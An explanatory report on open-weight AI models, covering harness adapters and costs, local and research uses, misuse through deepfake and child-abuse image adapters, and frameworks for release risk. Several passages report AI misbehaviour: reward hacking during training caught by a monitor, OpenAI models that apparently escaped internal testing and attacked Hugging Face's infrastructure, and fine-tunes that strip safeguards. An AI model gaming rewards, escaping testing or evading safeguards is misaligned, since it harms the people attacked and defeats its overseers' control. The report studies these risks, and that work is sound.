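These comparisons used the base model with its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before acting, turned off. With thinking on its highest setting, the unadapted model also scored 64.7% on the software repairs, and it scored 54.2% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 56.6% for the adapter. Changing this setting therefore raised accuracy about as much as training did.

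The adapter did about as well as thinking mode while generating far less text. The median repair took 7,900 generated tokens with the adapter and 34,400 with thinking. On Terminal-Bench the medians were 3,700 and 16,500. (These counts must measure something different from the announcement's average of 1,500, because an average can't be less than half the median.) An operator who pays for each generated token would pay less than a quarter as much with the adapter.

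Hugging Face repeated the exercise in December with six harnesses and Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. All six adapters reduced token use, by 14% to 45% on tasks the model solved both with and without the adapter. Accuracy gains were less consistent, with four adapters showing a statistically significant improvement on one or two measures and two showing none.

らぼまる's *Pi・Hermes Agent・Codex CLIアダプター、ローカル実行可能* (2026) reports that Inkling solved 70.8% of Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in three attempts with the pi adapter, compared with 56.2% for the base model. But PyTorchKR notes that the adapter's advantage under a one-hour time limit disappeared when the limit was four hours. The adapter probably did more to help the model finish sooner than to help it solve tasks that had been too hard for it.

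The December post invites readers to train an adapter for a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, and puts the cost at about $10. PyTorchKR points out that the recipe uses two H200 cards, which together cost $10 an hour on Hugging Face's service, and that the full run takes about 48 hours. At that rate, the full run costs about $480. Hugging Face earns money when people follow the recipe on its machines.

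Even so, people outside the company have started to use the method. By early December, Hugging Face listed about 200 published training runs under the "harness-adapter" tag, including some for 3D modelling. These runs may not all have produced useful adapters, so the count is better evidence of interest than of benefit.

### Could better prompts or software do as well?

The thinking-mode result raises the general objection that people may be training adapters when they could change something simpler. For example, in Hugging Face's own tests of a newer model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, with a limit of 32,000 output tokens, lowering the base model's reasoning effort from its highest setting worked at least as well as the adapter.

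Another option is to change the harness and leave the weights alone. In *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026), models improved their own harnesses by looking for patterns in their failures and proposing small changes. The system kept only the changes that passed regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything. On tasks held back for testing, the pass rates of three open-weight models rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, from 23.8% to 38.1% and from 42.9% to 57.1%. These gains are about as large as the pi adapter's, although the models started with a deliberately minimal harness that left plenty of room for improvement. The method doesn't require access to the weights, so it should also work with closed models.

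Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects accuracy. *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0 improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some models suit some harnesses better than others. A University of California, Berkeley study, summarised in PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), tested seven models in three harnesses and found that success rates hardly changed, but the cost of the same quality varied by up to five times. The results may differ because the studies compared different ranges of harnesses. The Berkeley result fits Hugging Face's finding that a better match between model and harness mainly saves tokens.

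Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) argues that prompting a stronger model costs too much compared with adapting an open one. The company retrained GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, for work in finance, law, consulting and operations. On the company's own set of tasks, the retrained model cost $0.13 per task and scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cost $8.19. The retrained model also came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which cost $1.26.

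Paper Instruments sells the model, and it ran the closed models at their most expensive reasoning setting. Its retraining also accounts for little of the price difference. The retraining raised scores by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks but reduced generated tokens by only 6.5%, so the base model must already have been nearly as cheap.

Closed models still have an advantage in some kinds of expert work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5, a closed model, led the open model Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional tasks. A lead of that size means that graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63% of the time.

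Adaptation makes the most sense for someone who repeats the same kind of task many times. Suppose an adapter costs $480 to train and generated text costs $1 per million tokens. If the adapter uses 26,500 fewer tokens per task than thinking mode, as it did on the software repairs, each task costs about 2.65 cents less. The savings cover the training cost after about 18,000 tasks. A company that runs coding agents all day could reach that number quickly, but most individuals would not.

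### Local knowledge and private data

The original developer may have no reason to serve a small group of users. Krikorian's first example is te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Māori people, which "has no commercial market to speak of". A broadcaster in the far north of the country builds speech models for it under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A foreign company would have had to persuade those communities to hand the recordings over. The example shows a need that the market doesn't meet, but it is weaker evidence of how well cheap adaptation works, because the broadcaster's work includes collecting the data and building the models.

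FlexOlmo is a modular language model from Ai2, designed so that organisations can train separate components on their own data without pooling it. Ai2 published the design, and researchers at the University of Southern Denmark extended it for Danish Foundation Models, a national project (Ai2, 2026). Their version, FlexMoRE, replaces most of the full-size components with much smaller low-rank adapters so that users can run the model on consumer hardware.

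Small size matters even more where there is no internet connection. Krikorian describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone. A closed model that runs only on its developer's servers would not work there. The protein-annotation project from the first section also needed only modest hardware.

Businesses have specialised needs as well. Microsoft and Hugging Face trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 office tasks, choosing ones that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They then tested it on 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel, car insurance and IT support, with 20 attempts at each. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026) gives these results:

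| Result on 507 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Average success on a single attempt | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Solved at least once in 20 attempts | 453 | 446 |

The training made the model more reliable but did not increase the number of tasks it could solve at least once. A business would probably value this, because an agent that gets an insurance claim right every time is more useful than one that gets it right half the time. Other people could not easily check the result, though. Microsoft did not release the 187 training tasks, and when PyTorchKR tried to follow the published instructions in October, a required data repository was unavailable.

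Downloads are a poor measure of benefit to small groups, which weakens the common objection that hardly anyone uses most derivatives. The Open Source Initiative notes that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. But a speech model for te reo Māori could never have many users by global standards, and a company's adapter for its own insurance claims might have no public downloads at all. Many of the unused models are probably abandoned experiments, though, and download figures don't distinguish those from models that are useful to a few people.

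### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who has a model's weights can record its intermediate results, change them and see how the output changes. Most interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers, relies on this. Someone who uses a closed model through a website sees only the text it produces. Developers of closed models can give outsiders similar access to researchers with the weights, but they choose who gets it and on what terms.

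Some of the research in the previous section also depended on open weights. Liu and colleagues could replace public adapters with random numbers only because they had downloaded both the adapters and the base model. If the adapters had existed only on a company's servers, outsiders could have measured the merged model's scores but not run the experiment that explained them.

Open training projects can help safety research too. Half of Hugging Face's December post is about problems that spoil reinforcement learning, including reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. The post reports how often a monitoring tool, safeagents, caught such attempts. Hugging Face released the tool and its November training tasks along with the adapters, so other researchers can look for the same behaviour.

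Supporters of openness disagree about whether releasing a model's weights is enough. A Mozilla article in Fortune (2026) argues that openness lets anyone "look under the hood", and that this transparency can make AI safe and accountable. The Open Source Initiative is more cautious, arguing that people who adapt a model without access to its training data and code inherit its developer's decisions but cannot fully examine them. Mozilla's own report found that none of 16 notable open releases included the training data information required by the Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

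Ai2 publishes its training data, evaluations and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when a behaviour first appeared and the data to look for its cause. The final weights alone don't contain that history. The Initiative's criticism is right about research into where a behaviour comes from, but matters less to someone who only wants an adapter to work.

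### Independence from the developer

Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* compares closed AI to rented housing, where "the landlord can change the terms anytime". A company that offers a model only through its own servers can raise the price, change how the model behaves or withdraw it. Withdrawal is especially serious for anyone with an adapter, because an adapter works only with the base model it was made for. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using both the model and the adapter.

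Open weights also limit what a developer can charge. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised the price of generated text on its service by 2.3 to 4.6 times. After such an increase, users of an open-weight model can move to another host or run the model themselves, and take their adapters with them.

Open licences also make permission simpler. Hugging Face released its pi adapter, and RadixArk its retrained version of the same Qwen model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the work without asking first. Buyers seem to care about this. In Mozilla's summary of its findings, 31% prioritised licensing terms and 26% prioritised ownership.

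Developers who run open models themselves have to do work that the provider of a closed model would otherwise do. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge with open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% named maintenance, and 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than the models' abilities. The survey partly supports this, since only 17% complained about the models' performance. But an organisation without technical staff may still be better off paying for access to a closed model.

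### What the original developer gains

A developer that publishes its weights hopes other people will make them more useful. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025) quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on why Meta released its Llama models: "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin". They also cite a leaked Google memo that recommended "letting open source work for us".

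Part of the benefit is free software and testing. Thinking Machines now has adapters for Inkling 2 Mini in six harnesses, trained and evaluated by Hugging Face's researchers. Hugging Face has also added MolmoAct 2, a robotics model from Ai2, to its free robotics library so people can run it on low-cost robot arms. Hugging Face is also roughly tripling Ai2's storage on its platform, to nearly two petabytes.

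Familiarity also matters. RadixArk kept the architecture, tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) and prompt format of Qwen3.8-27B, so software that runs Alibaba's model can also run RadixArk's. Each such derivative gives toolmakers another reason to support Alibaba's format. Developers who have learned to work with one Qwen model will also find the next one easier to adopt if the format stays similar.

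Users also report problems through GitHub, Hugging Face's discussion pages and chat groups. Developers can put a fix to the software around a model straight into the next release. An improvement to the weights is harder to carry over to a newly pretrained model, but the developer can still learn from the training recipe or use the same tasks to train its next model.

The community may contribute less than the idea of a flywheel suggests. Earlier research that Linåker and colleagues review found that users gather around a new model but soon move on to a newer one, and that many ask for documentation, support or wider access while few help improve the model. Linåker and colleagues describe the existing evidence on developers' motives as largely anecdotal. Their interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects found commercial aims, but also social and scientific ones, such as better support for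 neglected languages. Ben Burtenshaw, one of the four researchers, works at Hugging Face and co-wrote the posts on harness adapters.

None of these benefits directly funds the next round of pretraining. Thinking Machines can publish Inkling and earn money by selling a training service to people who want to adapt models. Meta could release Llama because advertising paid for it. A developer with nothing else to sell depends on investors, donors or governments, and might stop publishing its best weights when that money runs out. People could keep adapting the models they had already downloaded, but those models would become outdated.

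## The case that releasing weights gives up control over what is built

Once somebody has downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw that copy or stop it from working. Supporters of openness value this independence from the developer. Critics reply that it also protects people who use the model to cause harm.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made a detailed early case for this view. They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 arguably could not yet cause the most extreme harms. But they thought some later models might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and argued that developers should not release the weights of such models, at least at first.

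### Copies that nobody can recall or monitor

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once, refuse requests, close accounts or shut the model down. These controls work only because every request passes through the company's servers, so the company cannot apply them to copies that people download and run themselves.

Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete the copies they host. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on more than 100 experts, describes this as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. A determined person can still find a copy that someone has saved or reposted. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can ensure that every copy receives a safety update.

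Some users also have a reason to refuse such updates. As Seger and colleagues point out, a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants it will keep the old version. An update to ordinary software, by contrast, usually protects the person who installs it.

The developer also cannot see what people do with the weights. A company can inspect the training examples when customers fine-tune a model through its service, but when they work on their own machines it cannot see the examples, the adapter or how the adapter is used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that developers therefore cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. Some of them work at Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, so this is an admission from a developer that releases weights. The others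 work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety.

Khawam (2026), a legal writer, agrees in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control when they publish weights, but thinks governments can still act at certain chokepoints.

### One skilled person can supply everyone

Misusing a model costs far less than building one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents. Some misuse might need only a few answers, for example if one revealed a critical flaw in a power company's software. Adapters also make it cheap to modify a model.

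Most people still lack the skill to modify a model, but they may not need it. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on tools that other people have published.
- Skilled developers can train adapters on a single machine.
- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's.

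An open release reaches all four at once. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then only have to download it.

The typical user's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Suppose 5,000 people can make a certain harmful adapter, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making and sharing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

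### Judging a model by its worst derivative

A developer that cannot correct a mistake after release has to anticipate what other people will do with the model. The developer of a closed model can test the system as customers will use it, with its filters and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend measuring the most dangerous abilities that a well-resourced person could extract by fine-tuning. They also propose a lower capability limit for release than for a closed model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for tests under malicious fine-tuning.

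OpenAI tested deliberately harmful fine-tunes of its gpt-oss models before releasing the models in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company reported that these fine-tunes did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

A test before release can only cover methods the testers know about and can afford. Later, other people may have better training data, cheaper computing or another model to merge with the first. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that matching GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in June 2020 but about $450,000 by September 2022.

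Hugging Face's harness adapters show that outsiders can raise a model's scores considerably after release. But a thorough tester could have predicted most of that gain, because the unmodified model did almost as well in its thinking mode.

Critics often recommend releasing a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave it more time to find reasons to withhold the weights, but it still gave up control when it published them.

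### Adapters that depict real people

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched public platforms for models made to depict identifiable people. They first collected data on every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". They then labelled more than 15,000 versions of two popular image generators by hand, from their names and descriptions, and compared their findings with the platforms' rules. They generated no images, for ethical reasons.

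By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. About 80% of the models were low-rank adapters. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them, an average of about 5,300 downloads per account. Half of the accounts had uploaded just one model, and one had uploaded 975. These figures are strong evidence that a few makers can supply many more users.

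Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians, and 14 performed in adult films. Some subjects were hardly public figures. More than a thousand models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

The hand-labelled sample covered Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight generator released in August 2024. It left out models that few people had downloaded.

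| Base model family | Versions examined | Made to depict a real person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 7% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% |

Women were the subjects of 96% of these deepfake models. The share of Flux adapters on Civitai that depicted real people had reached 44% by December 2024. None of the descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned the subject's consent.

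It is harder to say how many of the models people used to make sexual images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had the tag "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Someone who downloaded a model might have made thousands of images with it or none. The study also missed models people shared privately. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the research, and Google sells closed image generators, but the main counts come from public listings.

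### Models for child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity whose analysts have legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material. In 2025 they found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse, according to the charity's *Harm without limits* (2026). That was 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026).

The total rose only modestly, but the number of AI-generated videos the analysts found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. If the 2025 total includes all of these, still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which the analysts recorded the child's sex.

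The number of reports containing such material rose faster, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). One report can contain many images, so the two counts can grow at different rates.

The charity also found the models themselves, including 202 offered on a single dark web forum in December 2025. Some of these reproduced the likeness of identified abuse victims, child actors and young influencers. Analysts have seen free adapters that depict a survivor they call Olivia, who is now in her twenties. People can use them to produce new abuse images of her long after the original crimes ended.

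Offenders on some of these forums advise one another to avoid cloud services, because a company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who use such services. This is good evidence that the loss of monitoring matters to people who intend harm, not only to developers.

The Internet Watch Foundation blames low-rank adapters for the rapid spread of AI-generated abuse material and describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice". Its yearly totals don't separate images made with adapters from other AI images, so they don't show how much of the growth adapters caused. AI material is also still a small share of all the abuse material the charity handles. But analysts cannot see models that offenders keep offline or exchange over encrypted networks, so the true number is probably much higher than the number found. The charity supports proposals to make such models illegal.

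### What is different about weights

Much of the argument applies to any published software. Programmers cannot recall downloaded copies of their code or see who changes them, and one skilled programmer can write a hacking tool that thousands of others use. Few people conclude that programmers should stop publishing code, so the case against releasing certain weights needs a reason beyond the fact that a release cannot be undone.

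Seger and colleagues consider the balance between attack and defence, using an earlier analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Publishing a program's code often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers could probably have found its flaws anyway, while publication lets more people look for fixes. A fix is usually easy to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

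Each of these advantages is weaker for AI models. A programmer can find the faulty line in a program, but researchers often cannot tell which of a model's billions of weights produce a bad behaviour. Retraining may reduce that behaviour without removing it, and many users will never install the corrected version. Addressing some harms also requires changes to laws or institutions. Attackers have also used open weights to develop prompts that defeat the safeguards of other companies' closed models.

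Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance differs between models and better defences may appear. Their conclusion fits the deepfake evidence well. If someone trains an adapter to reproduce a woman's likeness, she has no software flaw to patch to protect herself, and deleting one copy of the adapter leaves the others working.

Changing a model with an adapter mainly requires examples of the desired result, whereas changing ordinary software usually requires someone to understand its code. This difference is shrinking because AI can now write much of the code for ordinary software too.

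### Do image adapters predict other harms?

Evidence from image models shows that people will make harmful derivatives, share them widely and keep them in circulation. It is weaker evidence of whether adapted language models will help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems.

A fake intimate image can harm its subject as soon as someone shares it. Information about a pathogen harms nobody until someone obtains materials and succeeds in a laboratory, and other people can intervene along the way, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Cyberattacks fall in between, because malicious code can run immediately but its targets can repair their software, isolate infected machines and restore backups.

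The adapter's task is also different, because an image generator can already draw people and the adapter only has to add a particular face. Seger and colleagues expected that giving a model new dangerous abilities would be harder than removing some of its safeguards, because adding abilities takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. The danger in biology therefore depends heavily on what the base model has already learned.

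Hardware is also a bigger obstacle for the largest language models. Kimi-K3.1-Pro takes up about 1.4 TB even at four bits per weight, far more than a gaming card can hold. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from frontier open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced groups. If a group rents a training service, the service can inspect its training examples, which restores some of the lost monitoring. This protection will weaken if smaller models reach the same abilities.

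However, an adapter that helped someone carry out a biological attack could do great harm with far fewer than 15 million downloads. Deepfake adapters cause harm through many separate acts, but a single successful biological attack could kill thousands of people. Because such attacks would be rare, the lack of past incidents offers little reassurance.

The direct evidence on biological weapons is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was more reassuring, but it covered particular models from 2025 and provides little evidence about stronger ones.

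Many specialised biology tools are already open. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the same international report, notes that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. So about one in seven of the best-performing tools has high potential for misuse and is fully open source. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards. The misuse figures describe potential rather than actual attacks.

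AI models can already carry out cyberattacks on their own. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the models had escaped internal testing.

These were closed models, so OpenAI could stop running them. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, people may be able to download models with abilities similar to OpenAI's by late 2027, and nobody could switch off every copy. The case for caution is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than the image evidence alone suggests.

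### What supporters of openness answer

Supporters can also cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that keeping weights private does not guarantee control. Closed services also produce harmful images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Private weights can also leak, as happened in 2023 when Meta restricted its first Llama model to approved researchers and anyone could find the weights online within about a week. These cases weaken the contrast between open and closed models but do not remove it, because a company that discovers misuse of its own service can still change the service or shut it down.

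A second answer is that open weights also help defenders. A hospital or power company can adapt a model to find flaws in its own systems and respond to attacks, without sending sensitive data to an outside company. Tse and colleagues accept this, but say the benefit depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers. This answer is stronger for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair software, than for deepfakes.

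Hosting platforms can also limit harm without recalling every copy. In the hand-labelled sample, Hawkins and colleagues found 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai but 197 on Hugging Face, although anyone could download the same base models from either. The two sites attract different users, so their policies may not explain the whole gap. Still, the availability of weights alone did not determine how many harmful adapters people could easily find.

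Supporters of open weights also object that withholding them has drawbacks. An open letter in summer 2026 argued that open-weight models are important, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls "responsible openness" essential in a foreword to the 2026 international report. Seger and colleagues propose giving researchers and auditors special access to closed models instead, but this would not help a broadcaster or farmer who needs a model that no company can withdraw.

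Several critics do not oppose open release in general. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), warns that nobody can contain a model after release but rejects a simple choice between open and closed. Tse and colleagues leave the risk of AI systems escaping human control off their list because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They would still suspend the release of any model that crossed certain limits on dangerous capabilities. Supporters of open release reply that withholding a model may prevent very little harm if people can already download an equally capable one from another developer.

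## The case for judging added risk and assigning duties along the chain

Some researchers and officials would decide case by case whether a model should be released openly, based on the release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it would make possible beyond what people can already do. They would then give responsibility for each harm to whoever can best prevent it. That could be the model's developer, the person who trains an adapter, the hosting platform, or a company outside AI such as an email provider.

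### Estimating the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security for this purpose. Several of the 25 contributors worked at organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The method has six steps. Here is how they might apply to an adapter that helps a small open-weight model write phishing emails in Icelandic:

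1. Identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources. A small gang that speaks no Icelandic wants to steal bank customers' passwords.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the open model. The gang can already use a translation service or a closed chatbot, or pay a translator.
3. List the existing defences. Email filters check senders and links as well as wording, and many banks ask for a second confirmation before moving money.
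4. Look for evidence of added risk. The adapter matters only if its emails get past those defences and fool more people than the gang's next best option.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. An email provider could download the same adapter and train its filter on the output.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. One assumption is that filters work as well in Icelandic as in English.

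An invented example shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose the gang sends 100,000 emails and filters stop 95% of them, so 5,000 arrive. If 0.5% of recipients fall for a clumsy text and 1% fall for the adapter's text, the number of victims rises from 25 to 50. But if 0.9% would fall for text from a free translation service, the gang would have had 45 victims anyway, and the adapter adds only 5. If the email provider then improves its filter to stop 97.5% of the emails, only 25 people fall for the adapter's text.

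In this example the email provider is best placed to act, because its filter can catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong.

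Their own assessments differed by type of harm. They judged the added risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, because a shared fine-tuned model is much easier to use than photo-editing software. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, but feasible to crack down on models made specifically to produce such images.

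Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about security flaws is now out of date. They had found no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for flaws, and they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites this as a reason not to release weights indiscriminately. An open-weight model with the same abilities would need a new assessment.

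Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method covers only part of a release decision. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it cannot cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

### Monitoring and release decisions

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, compared three policies for open weights: restricting them, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring, with no restrictions on the models then available. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and then regulate whichever part of the chain was causing a problem.

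This advice relied on abilities the government did not yet have. NTIA acknowledged that it could not effectively monitor many of the risks or respond to them. It also wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even with perfect forecasts of what models will be able to do, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

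In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and left release decisions to developers. Its position on restrictions was therefore the same as the agency's, but it supported openness more actively.

Some developers now use added risk to decide how much testing a model needs. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed ones. A model that equals them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. The result places the model in one of three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, or no release for now.

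Tse and colleagues would also set the acceptable level of risk according to how strong society's defences are, such as whether companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. This is sensible in principle but awkward for open weights, because people in countries with weak defences can download the same file as everyone else.

Thinking Machines applied a similar test before publishing its Inkling models in July 2026. It ran its own evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The modified versions did about as well as existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

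### The missing technical tools

A duty is useful only if someone can carry it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list 16 unsolved problems in five areas:

| Area | Aim | Example of an unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model | Whether filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computers |
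| Training methods | Make safeguards hard to remove | How to stop a model from using dangerous information that a user gives it |
| Evaluation | Test what a model can do after someone has modified it | Which of the many possible modifications to test |
| Deployment | Widen access gradually | How to keep users from reconstructing the parts of a model that the developer withholds |
| Provenance | Identify a model and its ancestors | How to trace a merge with several parents |

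They also read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported testing the model after harmful fine-tuning, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering, staged deployment or methods for tracing the model. Developers may have used methods they did not document, but outsiders could not have known about them.

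Practice has improved at some companies since then. The documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 covered none of the five areas, but about a year later the company released GLM-5.3 in stages. Thinking Machines has reported tests of modified Inkling models, so OpenAI is no longer the only developer to report such work.

### Access between closed and open

A staged release like that of GLM-5.3 can also give security experts time to repair their systems. Researchers might get controlled access to the weights while the public uses the model only through a monitored service. Thinking Machines says these stages need not end in open weights, but it has not yet specified what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

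A developer can also split a model, keeping some layers on its own servers while users run the rest. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model, and Casper and colleagues say researchers do not yet know how easily users could reconstruct the missing layers. Another idea is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but even small language models now have billions.

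Hosted fine-tuning, in which a company trains the model on examples that customers send, is already widely used. The company can refuse the job if it objects to the examples.

In early 2025, Microsoft described strict checks for its service that fine-tunes closed models. If the system found harmful content above a set level of severity, the job failed and the customer received a message naming the category, such as self-harm. After a successful job, Microsoft tested the new model for harmful responses before the customer could use it. Customers use the finished model through Microsoft's servers and don't receive its weights, so the company can still withdraw it.

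Such checks can also block legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer complains that the company rejected training files as unsafe although they contained nothing prohibited. Another user objects that a dataset can pass and then fail a month later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the files were harmless, but the customers had no explanation they could use to fix the problem.

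Checks can also miss harmful jobs. Casper and colleagues note that hosts still have no reliable way to detect disguised harmful data. The maker of the Icelandic phishing adapter might not need to disguise the training data, because they could use ordinary bank letters, which the host would have little reason to object to.

Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, offers less lasting control because it trains adapters for open-weight models. The company says hosts of such services can monitor usage, maintain safeguards and revoke access. However, its *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to download the trained weights and links to instructions for publishing them on Hugging Face. Customers can export a complete merged model or, as *Convert to PEFT LoRA Adapter* describes, a separate adapter. Closing a customer's account would prevent more training on Tinker but would not disable an adapter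 the customer had already downloaded.

In hosted fine-tuning, lasting control therefore comes from withholding the base model. If Thinking Machines offered an unreleased model on Tinker, a downloaded adapter would be useless without that model. But the company published Inkling's weights and offered fine-tuning at the same time, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Hosted fine-tuning was an extra service for Inkling rather than a trial period before release.

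During a trial period, the developer would also have to decide whether to screen training data. Rejecting harmful training jobs would prevent some misuse immediately but teach the developer less about what will happen once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer preparing an open release would usually accept all data, because it wants to see how people would misuse the model.

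### Small risks that add up

Critics of open release object that developers can greatly increase the total risk without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 5% over the models already available, and each developer considers that acceptable. After 20 releases, the risk is about 2.65 times the original level (1.05²⁰).

The Inkling assessment shows how this could happen. Thinking Machines compared its models with other open-weight models, and the next developer can now include Inkling in its own comparison. The company's conclusion may well be correct for Inkling, but a series of such conclusions provides little evidence about whether the overall risk is acceptable.

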